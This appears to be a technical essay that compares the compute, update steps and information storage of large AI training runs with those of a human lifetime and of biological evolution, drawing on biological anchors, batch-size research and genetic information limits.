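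How much luck could add to the anchor also depends on the number of hard steps. If each is very unlikely within the available time *T*, the chance of completing *N* of them in sequence is proportional to *T*ᴺ. Erdil applies this in a comment on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, using Hanson's model of how civilizations spread through the universe. He takes from it that a planet has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing an expanding civilization in 10 billion years. To bring the chance close to 1, the time, and with it the computation, has to increase by a factor of

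10^(20/N)

This is 100 if there were ten hard steps, about 5 million if there were three, and the full 10²⁰ if there was only one. Running evolution for longer helps much more than running it on more planets because every step gets more time. Ahuja and Schmidt give three to twelve steps as Hanson's plausible range and put the correction at up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to as much as 10⁴⁷ FLOP. They think the anchor may need no correction if the abilities that matter most for general intelligence developed in the last 10 million years.

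Luck affects only the cost of repeating evolution. However improbable our history was, animals on Earth performed the same number of operations.

### Why the process was wasteful

Other considerations make the anchor too high as an estimate of what engineers would need. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Greater intelligence could also leave an animal with fewer offspring, because a larger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature, especially where most animals died before they could use what they learned. Mutations that have killed their carriers every time also keep recurring, and evolution has no mechanism for using the effects of one mutation to predict those of a similar one.

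Cotra adds that animal populations depended on how many animals the environment could feed, and were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a very noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can die in a flood. Engineers could use smaller populations and test directly for the abilities they wanted. They might also be able to judge an organism without simulating its brain for a whole lifetime.

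Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating the total saving, which they say might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic covered in the 2023 review, considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would reduce the weight on the evolution anchor from Cotra's 10% to 3%.

The results of training runs also suggest that training can take far less compute than evolution did. If animals collectively performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the reference run used as many operations as four seconds of evolution. Cotra made the same comparison with AlphaStar, whose entire training used less than a second's worth. She argued that if training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals with neurons, but it could play StarCraft II. One commenter on Erdil's question argues that the anchor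 predicts the success of AI training so poorly that it deserves no further consideration. Erdil replies that the anchor is an upper limit, so success with much less compute does not contradict it.

Despite these savings, Cotra left the anchor at 10⁴¹. She thought she might also have missed some computation, such as signalling in the cells from which neurons evolved. For very simple animals, simulating the DNA might take more operations than simulating the nervous system.

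### The human line alone

Most of the 10⁴¹ operations took place in animals that were nothing like people. A narrower count includes only hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Six million years is 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds. If 10,000 to 100,000 hominins were alive at any time, each with a brain that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total is:

1.9 × 10¹⁴ s × (10⁴ to 10⁵ brains) × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 2 × 10³³ to 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP

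This is seven or eight orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure. The assumed population is low. Shulman and Bostrom say only that there were fewer than 10 million humans before agriculture, and assuming 10 million throughout the period would raise the total to 2 × 10³⁶. Early hominins had brains about a third the size of ours, but allowing for this would lower the total by less than a factor of three.

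The narrow count, which covers only hominins, makes sense for comparing people with other apes. But the first hominins already had large brains that could see, remember and learn from others, and the count leaves out the evolution that produced those abilities. A network that starts from random weights has none of them, so the history of all nervous systems is a closer match for pretraining. The hominin figure is useful mainly as a test, because it is close to the lowest reasonable count of evolution's operations.

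### Where today's runs fall

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between a lifetime (10²⁴ FLOP) and all of brain evolution (10⁴¹ FLOP) is about 3 × 10³² FLOP. Grok 4's training run, the largest known to Epoch AI, used less than a 600,000th of that. The table also includes the extrapolated figure for December 2026, and it uses the smaller population of 10,000 for hominins.

| Training run | FLOP | Orders of magnitude above a lifetime | Orders of magnitude below hominin evolution | Orders of magnitude below all brain evolution |
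|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 | 6.6 | 14.3 |
| Largest runs of December 2026 (extrapolated) | 5 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 | 5.6 | 13.3 |

Measured in operations, AI training is far closer to a human lifetime than to the evolution of brains. Grok 4's training run is also much closer to a lifetime than to hominin evolution alone, but the extrapolated run is closer to a lifetime by only about two orders of magnitude.

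None of the upward corrections could change this result, because they only move evolution further away. For Grok 4 to be equally far from both, evolution's total would have to be as low as

(5 × 10²⁶)² ÷ 10²⁴ = 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP

That is nearly twelve orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure. Shulman and Bostrom mention savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, of which only 25 would be enough to close that gap. However, the reduced total would be for a much more efficient search than the one that took place, so it would no longer measure evolution.

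The brain's assumed computing rate matters more. If it is 10¹³ FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range for counting spikes, a lifetime falls to 10²² FLOP and hominin evolution to between 2 × 10³¹ and 2 × 10³². Grok 4 is then about halfway between them, 4.7 orders of magnitude above a lifetime and 4.6 to 5.6 below hominin evolution. The extrapolated run would be nearer to hominin evolution. The result for all animals still holds even if the figure for worms also falls a hundredfold. The total for evolution is then 10³⁹, and the extrapolated run is 5.7 orders of magnitude above a lifetime and 11.3 below evolution.

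Fivefold annual growth in training compute adds 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. If growth continued at that rate, the largest runs would pass the halfway point to hominin evolution in 2028, assuming the central brain estimate and the smaller hominin population. They would pass the halfway point to all brain evolution in late 2033.

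## Update steps: weight changes, synaptic changes and generations

Counting data and operations leaves out how often a learner changes. Each optimizer step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so the number of steps is the number of times training can build on what the network has already learned.

### Steps in a training run

The reference run took about 1.15 million steps in pretraining, and post-training added few. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 8,500 to 9,000 steps for each round of imitation training. There were six rounds, so they added at most 54,000 steps in total, even if each round continued from the last.

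Two projects published exact step counts in 2026. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion parameters. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two smaller Japanese models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large open-weight model in two sizes and gives the training tokens and largest batch for each. Dividing the tokens by the largest batch gives a minimum number of steps, because the batches started out smaller. The figures for GPT-3, PaLM and Kimi K2 come from a list of published schedules in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026).

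| Model | Pretraining tokens | Largest batch (tokens) | Optimizer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 3.2 million | at least 94,000 |
| PaLM (2022) | 780 billion | 4.2 million | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (reference run, 2024) | 15.6 trillion | 16 million | 1.15 million |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 231,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 94.4 million | at least 350,000 |
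| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 75.5 million | at least 424,000 |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters (2026) | 15.1 trillion | 33.6 million | 450,000 |
| K2-Horizon, 32 billion parameters (2026) | 21.9 trillion | 19.9 million | 1.1 million |
| LLM-jp-4, 32 billion parameters (2026) | 10.5 trillion | 8.4 million | 2.0 million |
| LLM-jp-4, 8 billion parameters (2026) | 10.5 trillion | 8.4 million | 3.5 million |

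All of these runs took between about 100,000 and a few million steps. Step counts have grown much more slowly than token counts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 110 times as many tokens as GPT-3 but took only about four times as many steps, because its batches were 30 times larger.

Reinforcement learning takes even fewer steps. Qwen-CUA, a 397-billion-parameter model that operates a computer through its screen, was updated 1,000 times in a full run. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 128 tasks, with up to 100 turns per attempt (*Qwen-CUA*, 2026), so the full run included about two million attempts. In an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. The model generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps.

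Reinforcement learning papers use "step" in different senses. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports a run of 500 steps for a model learning to use tools. In each step, the model produced 1,280 attempts, and the training software went through them four times in groups of 64, changing the weights after every group. That makes 80 weight changes per step and 40,000 in the whole run. Even 40,000 would add only about a tenth to the number of pretraining steps for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

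### A brain's updates

Pope estimates the number of updates in a human generation by assuming that a brain makes two per second for 20 years:

2 updates per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

He calls the rate conservative but gives no neuroscience to support it. Leaving out eight hours of sleep a day would reduce the total to about 840 million.

The best evidence for a rate like this may be in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that makes movements accurate. Its main output neurons, called Purkinje cells, each receive strong input from a single fibre that fires about once a second. In a theory that David Marr and James Albus developed around 1970, this fibre signals an error, and each pulse weakens the synapses that were active just before it, which is quite like an optimizer step. Other possible rates are a little higher. People move their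 eyes to a new target about three times a second. In the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events, activity rises and falls several times a second, and experiments on rats have found that the timing of an input within this cycle affects whether synapses strengthen or weaken.

But none of these alters the whole brain at once. The error signals reach different Purkinje cells at different times, and most synapses elsewhere have no such input. Each synapse changes mainly in response to nearby activity. In a common laboratory experiment, a synapse strengthens if the receiving neuron fires within about 20 milliseconds after the signal arrives, and weakens if it fires shortly before. A clear effect usually takes dozens of repetitions. Other kinds of synaptic change depend on events several seconds apart. For a change to last more than a few hours, the neuron generally has to make new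 proteins, and sleep appears to strengthen some memories long after the experience. So it is unclear when one update ends and the next begins, or whether the brain has updates at all in the sense that a training run does.

Two updates a second is a reasonable guess at how often the brain encounters something it could learn from, but other definitions of an update give very different totals. If each night's sleep counts as one update, there are only 7,300 in 20 years, and the reference run took about 160 times as many steps.

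We can also count changes to individual connections. The reference run changed 405 billion weights 1.15 million times, for a total of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ changes. A brain with 150 trillion synapses, each changing once a day for 20 years, would make 1.1 × 10¹⁸, or about twice as many. If instead a synapse changed slightly every time a spike arrived, Carlsmith's figure of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second would give between 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²³ changes over the same 20 years. The brain's total could therefore be anywhere from roughly equal to the run's to a million times larger, depending on how often a typical synapse changes.

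### Generations

In evolution, the closest thing to a step is a generation. Assuming that the human and chimpanzee lines split 6.5 million years ago and that a generation has lasted 25 years since then, there have been

6,500,000 ÷ 25 = 260,000 generations

The generation time is the average age of parents when their offspring are born, not the age at which animals first breed. Kevin Langergraber and colleagues (2012) found an average of about 25 years in wild chimpanzees. Richard Wang and colleagues (2023) used mutations in modern genomes to estimate an average of 26.9 years for humans over the past 250,000 years. The date of the split between humans and chimpanzees is less certain, and estimates of 5 to 10 million years ago would give 200,000 to 400,000 generations at 25 years each.

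Our ancestors have gone through roughly 10⁸ to 10⁹ generations since the first neurons appeared 600 million years ago. The total depends mostly on small animals that bred quickly. The last 60 million years, when our ancestors were primates, account for only about 12 million generations if the average generation was five years. Before that, our ancestors included small sea animals, fish, early land animals and shrew-sized mammals. Living animals of these kinds have generation times from a few months to several years. Over those 540 million years, an average of five years gives 108 million generations, and an average of six months gives 1.1 billion.

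This count covers only the human lineage. The nematode *C. elegans* can complete a generation in three or four days in a laboratory, so a lineage of similar worms could have had about 60 billion generations in the same time. But generations in separate lineages don't build on one another, so the worms' generations should not be added to the human count.

### Fewer steps than a childhood

The table puts the counts side by side, using Pope's rate for the brain.

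| Process | Steps | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Generations since the split from chimpanzees | 260,000 | 5.4 |
| Reference run | 1.15 million | 6.1 |
| Generations since the first neurons | 10⁸ to 10⁹ | 8 to 9 |
| Brain updates in 20 years | 1.26 billion | 9.1 |

The reference run used 78,000 times as much language as a person does growing up, but took about 1,100 times fewer update steps. It took about four times as many steps as there have been hominin generations. The step counts for the largest K2-Horizon model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are within a factor of two of the number of generations.

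Evolution involved vastly more operations than a lifetime, and training falls between them. By this count of updates, however, one person's brain makes more updates than there have been generations since the first neurons, and training makes fewer than either. Training falls between the two only if evolution is counted from the split from chimpanzees 6.5 million years ago.

A training run has so few steps because each one uses a huge amount of text. A batch of 16 million tokens contains more words than a child in the Denver recordings would hear from adults in two and a half years, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batch contains nearly 16 years' worth. If a person makes two updates a second, that is about six for every token of language they hear or read. A model can't use anything it learns from one batch until the next, whereas a child can use a word learned in the morning to understand a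 sentence that afternoon.

Step size also varies. In the reference run, the learning rate fell from a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁷, so by the end the same slope changed the weights by a hundredth as much. Li and colleagues use a formula for the loss in which the term for progress from the starting point depends on the sum of all the learning rates, not on the number of steps. In that term, a hundred small steps count the same as one step a hundred times larger. Their proof covers only a simple optimizer and a loss surface with a single valley, but the formula also closely fitted their measurements of language models.

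### How developers choose the batch size

A larger batch lets more chips work at the same time, and fewer steps then get through the same data. It also gives a more accurate estimate of how the loss depends on each weight. Write *G* for the slope over all possible training text, with one number per weight, and tr(Σ) for the total variance of the slopes from individual examples. With *B* examples in a batch, the average squared length of the measured slope is

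|*G*|² + tr(Σ)/*B*

The first term is the signal and the second is noise. They are equal when

*B* = tr(Σ)/|*G*|²

In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this as an estimate of the critical batch size, above which larger batches begin to waste data. When the batch is much smaller than the critical size, the measured slope is mostly noise. Doubling the batch then makes each step about twice as useful, provided that the developer also raises the learning rate, so training reaches the same loss in half as many steps with the same data. When the batch is much larger than the critical size, the measured slope is already accurate, so doubling the batch hardly improves each step and halves the number of steps that a fixed amount of text allows.

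The derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, but neither assumption holds for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the critical size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved copies of two models from various points in training and trained each copy on 2 billion more tokens with several batch sizes. They defined the critical size as the largest one that did not noticeably increase the loss. It was near zero at the beginning of training, grew quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise formula underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

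They then trained a model with 1 billion parameters, doubling the batch size twice as the critical batch size grew. The model reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps, so neither the data nor the model required the extra steps.

### The same data in a hundred times more steps

Critical batch size appears to grow with the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to experiments in 2024:

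critical batch size in tokens ≈ 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For the reference run's 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives about 36 million. That is a long extrapolation, since *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* applies the formula only to runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens. If it holds, Meta could have used any batch size up to about 36 million tokens and obtained roughly the same model from the same text. The number of operations would also have been almost the same, because the cost depends on parameters and tokens. Only the number of steps would have changed:

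| Batch size (tokens) | Steps for 15.6 trillion tokens | Compared with hominin generations | Compared with 20 years of brain updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 52 million | 200 times as many | 24 times fewer |
| 3 million | 5.2 million | 20 times as many | 240 times fewer |
| 30 million | 520,000 | twice as many | 2,400 times fewer |

With the smallest batch, the run would be 1.4 orders of magnitude away from a childhood and 2.3 from hominin evolution. With the largest, it would be 3.4 orders of magnitude away from a childhood and 0.3 from hominin evolution. The choice of batch size can therefore change which of the two the run is closer to, without changing the model's training data or, as far as the formula can be trusted, how well it learns.

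Nobody has tested the whole hundredfold range on a run this large. In the closest experiment, which was much smaller, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens, adjusting the learning rate for each batch size. As the batches grew, the number of steps fell from about 40,000 to about 5,000, but the best loss changed by no more than 0.004.

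Other developers have found that smaller batches do somewhat better. In tests on 400 billion tokens, Liu and colleagues cut the batch from 4 million tokens to 2 million and then to 1 million, and scores on their test questions improved each time. By the formula, the critical size for that much data is about 6.5 million tokens, so all three sizes should have done about equally well. The K2 Team had planned batches of 67 million tokens for its largest model, close to those of DeepSeek-V3. *K2-Horizon* reports that halving the batch in small trials reduced the training loss by 3 to 5%. On text held back from training, the gain was about 1% at most, and one of the three trials did very slightly worse. The team halved the planned batch, which doubled the number of steps from about 225,000 to 450,000.

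Hardware usually prevents developers from using the smallest batches. Liu's team chose a batch of 2 million tokens over 1 million for the first phase of their 8-billion-parameter model because the smaller batch would not have kept their chips busy. Their other model's batch was twice as large in that phase, which is the only reason it took 2.0 million steps instead of 3.5 million. Meta used up to about 16,000 chips for the reference run, so with a batch of 300,000 tokens each chip would have processed fewer than 20 tokens per step.

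### The noise in a generation

A generation also combines many experiences into one change. If 10,000 hominins were alive and each lived for 25 years, their 250,000 years of life affected the next generation's genes only through how many surviving children each had. Because births are spread over time, a population doesn't update at any single moment. Pope thinks a single brain update probably accumulates more information than a generation does. His argument about nested learning starts from the roughly one billion updates each person's brain makes before the genes change once.

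A larger population reduces the effect of chance, somewhat as a larger batch does in training. In a breeding population of *N* individuals, selection has little effect on a gene variant whose advantage is much smaller than 1/(2*N*), which is one part in 20,000 for 10,000 individuals. A variant that increases the number of surviving offspring by 1% per copy is far above this threshold but still spreads slowly. If it makes up half the gene copies in the population, one generation of selection raises its share from 50% to about 50.25%. A new variant with this advantage disappears by chance about 98% of the time. Otherwise, it takes around 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years, to spread to everyone. The 260,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees would be enough for about 130 such changes in succession, although many variants can spread at once.

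A developer who enlarges the batch can usually also raise the learning rate, and so make more progress per step. A larger population produces more new variants and lets selection act on smaller advantages, but it doesn't make a variant with a 1% advantage spread any faster. Such a variant takes slightly longer to reach everyone, because there are more individuals to replace.

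## Information retained: genome, synapses and weights

The last of the four quantities is the information each process retains. We can estimate this in bits for a genome, an adult brain and a trained model, although the brain estimate takes some guesswork.

### The size of each store

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to write down:

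3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the size as 3 gigabytes. This common mistake counts each base pair as a whole byte, which makes the genome four times too large. (Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little.)

Much of the genome probably has little effect on the organism. Only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins, although some of the rest controls when and where genes are active, which is important for building a brain. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that less than 15% of human DNA is under detectable selection. That is at most about 110 megabytes, and the information it holds is probably less, because many of these stretches would work equally well with a different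 sequence. The rest of the genome could still hold a fair amount of information if selection slightly biases a very large number of positions. So 750 megabytes is an upper limit, and the useful content is probably several times smaller.

An adult brain has around 150 trillion synapses. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues found about 26 distinguishable synapse sizes in a small piece of rat hippocampus, which is 4.7 bits per synapse. At that rate, a human brain could store 7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or nearly 90 terabytes, about 120,000 times as much as the genome. This doesn't count the pattern of connections between neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues estimate that describing the wiring of the cortex alone might take at least 10¹⁵ bits.

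These figures describe how much synapses could hold, which is far more than people have been shown to remember. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from experiments on reading and picture memory that an adult retains about 10⁹ bits. His estimate doesn't cover skills like seeing and walking, which must also take up a lot of the brain's capacity. Nobody knows where the amount learned in a lifetime falls between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ bits.

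### How much a weight can store

The reference model's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but a trained weight holds much less than 16 bits of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the amount by training small models on random token sequences. These sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

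Writing down a random sequence of *S* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* takes *S* × log₂ *V* bits. A model that gives the sequence a probability of *p* makes it possible to write it in −log₂ *p* bits, so the model must contain the difference:

bits memorized = *S* × log₂ *V* + log₂ *p*

The number of bits memorized is zero for a model that guesses at random and *S* × log₂ *V* for one that has learned the sequence perfectly. Morris and colleagues added up the bits over all the training sequences and increased the number of sequences until the total stopped growing. This maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter across models with between 80,000 and 7 million parameters. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.83.

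Other experiments have produced lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris's method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of weights added to a finished model, and found up to 2.00 bits per parameter. That figure is a lower bound, partly because the training was short.

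If the range of 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter also applies to a model some 60,000 times larger than any in Morris's capacity tests, the reference model can hold between 3.2 × 10¹¹ and 1.5 × 10¹² bits. That is 50 to 240 times the maximum for a human genome.

At 4 bits per token, the reference corpus contains 6.2 × 10¹³ bits, at least 40 times the model's capacity, so the model has to store general patterns rather than passages. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized particular passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less as they began to learn general patterns.

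### How fast selection can add information

The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated how quickly natural selection adds information to a genome in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same result would arise by chance. If selection raises a useful gene variant from a fraction *p*₀ of the gene's copies in a population to 100%, the gain is −log₂ *p*₀ bits. A variant that starts as one copy in 1,024 therefore adds 10 bits.

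Spreading a variant has a cost, called the substitutional load, because until everyone has the variant, the average individual is less fit than one that carries it. In a simple model where the variant gives an advantage of *s*, the shortfall in each generation is *s*(1 − *p*), and *p* grows by *sp*(1 − *p*). Each small increase d*p* therefore costs d*p*/*p*. Adding up these costs from *p*₀ to 1 gives −ln *p*₀, however large or small the advantage. This is the information gained multiplied by ln 2, so a population that bears a load of *L* per generation gains

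*L* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 *L* bits per generation

Kimura used a load of 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits. He estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, over the past 500 million years.

Robert Worden derived a different limit in 1995 from the number of offspring. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends it against later criticism. He counts only information that shows in an animal's body or behaviour. For example, if half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only the blue, the species has gained one bit. In a stable population, two of each pair's *N* offspring survive to breed, so over the long run selection adds less than about

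log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation

This is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. Worden expects real rates to be much lower. He imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify, raises fitness by 20%, and evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each adding 2%. At each stage, about one animal in 16 has the right combination by chance, and its descendants need around 130 generations to become half the population. The whole organ takes 1,300 generations to evolve, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

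### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction lets a population gain information much faster than mutation alone. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. If the positions start out random, the number of good ones varies between individuals by about √*G*/2, so keeping the fitter half raises the average by an amount proportional to √*G*. Sex then shuffles the survivors' genes into new combinations, which restores much of the variation. MacKay's population gained at most about one bit per generation with mutation alone, while with sex a genome of 10⁸ bits could gain on the order of 10,000.

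Worden calls it "absurd" to assume that the fitness effects of good genes add up. The enzymes in a chain of reactions all have to work, so their effects on fitness multiply, and an eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together. This is a good objection to applying MacKay's rate to the invention of new organs, but it is weaker for traits such as height or brain size, which depend on many genes with small, roughly additive effects.

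Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound. They compare how likely each possible state of a population is with selection and without it, and define information as the difference between the two distributions, measured in bits. The most that selection can add in one generation is

*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the size of the population, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how unequal reproductive success is. It is the sum of *x* × *w* × log₂ *w* over all genotypes, where *x* is a genotype's share of the population and *w* is its fitness relative to the average.

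Kimura's and Worden's limits lack the factor of *N* because they do not account for chance. Strong selection can spread a variant through a population in a few generations, but most of its effect is to speed up the change rather than determine the outcome. Weak selection only shifts the odds of an outcome that chance would otherwise decide, and this can yield up to *N* times as much information for the same inequality in reproductive success. In a simulation with 40 individuals and 1,000 gene positions, selection maintained 88 bits of information, with less than a tenth of a bit at each position. Fitness effects in this simulation multiplied, as Worden says they should.

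In an example from Hledík and colleagues, a sexually reproducing population of 10,000 with a *C* of 0.03 can gain up to 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill 10% of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions would have reversed earlier gains.

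The limit on how much information selection can protect from mutation needs a similar correction. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky argued from Worden's rate that mammals could maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. He later added a note to *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* saying that a simulation with sexual reproduction had not matched this limit. When Wei Dai rewrote the program, the amount of information that could be maintained grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues' formula for weak selection gives the same relationship when the population is large enough for mutations to be common.

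The table applies each rate to the 260,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees and to 10⁸ generations since the first neurons, the low end of the estimate for the human line.

| Basis for the rate | Bits per generation | Since the split from chimpanzees | Since the first neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 75,000 bits (9 kilobytes) | 2.9 × 10⁷ bits (3.6 megabytes) |
| Worden, four offspring per pair | 1 | 260,000 bits (33 kilobytes) | 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) |
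| Hledík and colleagues, worked example | 600 | 1.6 × 10⁸ bits (20 megabytes) | more than the genome can hold |
| MacKay, genome of 10⁸ bits | about 10,000 | the full 10⁸ bits | the full 10⁸ bits |

These totals are for the whole organism. For illustration, Worden assumes that a tenth of a bit per generation goes to the nervous system, or 10 million bits over 100 million generations. He treats this as a rough upper limit on the design information in any animal's brain. Because the human brain has been expanding for only about 2 million years, he concludes that it has at most a few percent more design information than the brains of other primates, and that the expansion mostly added more of the same circuits. The higher rates would allow much more new design in that time.

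### The genomic bottleneck

A genome of 6 × 10⁹ bits is too small to list a brain's connections, which would take 10¹⁵ bits to describe. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this the genomic bottleneck and infers that the genome must encode rules for wiring a brain.

A very small animal's genome has room to list all the connections between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which has about 90,000 entries, while its genome can hold 2 × 10⁸ bits. Mammals evolved larger brains without larger genomes, and mice and people have genomes of nearly the same size. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a simple list of a mouse brain's connections would take about 10 terabytes, some 13,000 times what the mouse's genome can hold.

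Patel's argument that pretraining doesn't stand in for evolution rests on this bottleneck. He puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, or about 10 terabytes at 16 bits each. In his view, evolution found the equivalent of good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and loss functions, while the brain's parameters come from experience. Patel credits Adam Marblestone with the view that the loss functions mattered more. In a brain, these would include whatever makes a baby find food, warmth and faces rewarding. Byrnes similarly sees evolution as a search for learning rules. The correct figure for the genome's capacity is a quarter of Patel's, which makes his argument slightly stronger.

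### Short programs and large brains

A short program can produce a very large structure. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, describes a grid of any size. A small genome could therefore specify a large, capable brain if the brain's wiring is regular enough, but it can't specify 10¹⁵ bits of arbitrary detail. A genome of 6 × 10⁹ bits can take at most 2 to the power of 6 × 10⁹ forms, so it can specify at most that many inherited designs, out of a vastly larger number of possible brains.

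Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through a bottleneck by using a small network, the "genome", to generate the weights of a larger one. Each neuron in the larger network had a binary label. The small network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used it to generate a new large network. They then repeated the cycle, running it 500 times for handwritten digits.

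| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before any further training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on both tasks. In the video game BeamRider, the generated network played almost as well as a fully trained one even at about 3,500-fold compression. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal must run, 4.9-fold compression gave nearly full performance from the start. The animal also ran normally with the compressed networks, whereas ordinary training often produced odd solutions such as sliding on its back.

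So a small description can hold skill and not only a tendency to learn. But the generated networks did not learn faster than random ones. On the photographs, they followed the same learning curve as a random network but started further along it. The digit network's inherited weights slowed learning to recognize clothes, although weights from the photograph task did help with house numbers. The experiment did not reproduce people's advantage over language models, which is that they learn more from each example. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that the method could also be extended to rules for learning.

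Unlike evolution, the experiment also used gradient descent to pass what the large network had learned directly into the small one after each cycle, as if children inherited their parents' memories. Natural selection would have had to find the same description from survival alone. The network behind the 94% score had 1,973 parameters, or about 7,100 bits at 3.6 bits each. At one bit per generation, evolution would need about 7,100 generations to acquire that much information for a single simple task. A human brain would also need far more compression, by a factor of at least 100,000.

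Animals are better evidence that genomes can carry specific skills. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds turtle hatchlings that head for the sea and mice that react to looming shapes. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned this by imitation.

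Patel's summary is too narrow because evolution can supply particular behaviours as well as settings and rewards. But in mammals, inherited structure often provides a framework that experience fills in. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they leave the nest, but the content of the map depends on where they are. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they have to learn who is who. The bottleneck rules out inheriting anything like the factual knowledge in a language model's weights, but inherited expectations about objects and people could be compact enough to fit through it, and they might help children learn from so little data.

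### The genome anchor

Evolution never searched through all possible brains, only through genomes that grow into brains. Cotra's genome anchor builds on this. It assumes the same 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as her neural network hypotheses but only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte in the genome. Like evolution, it has a long horizon, with training episodes that last between 1 and 32 years and typically about 5. Her median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP then corresponds to about two billion such episodes:

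10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds × 2 × 10⁹ episodes ≈ 3 × 10³³ FLOP

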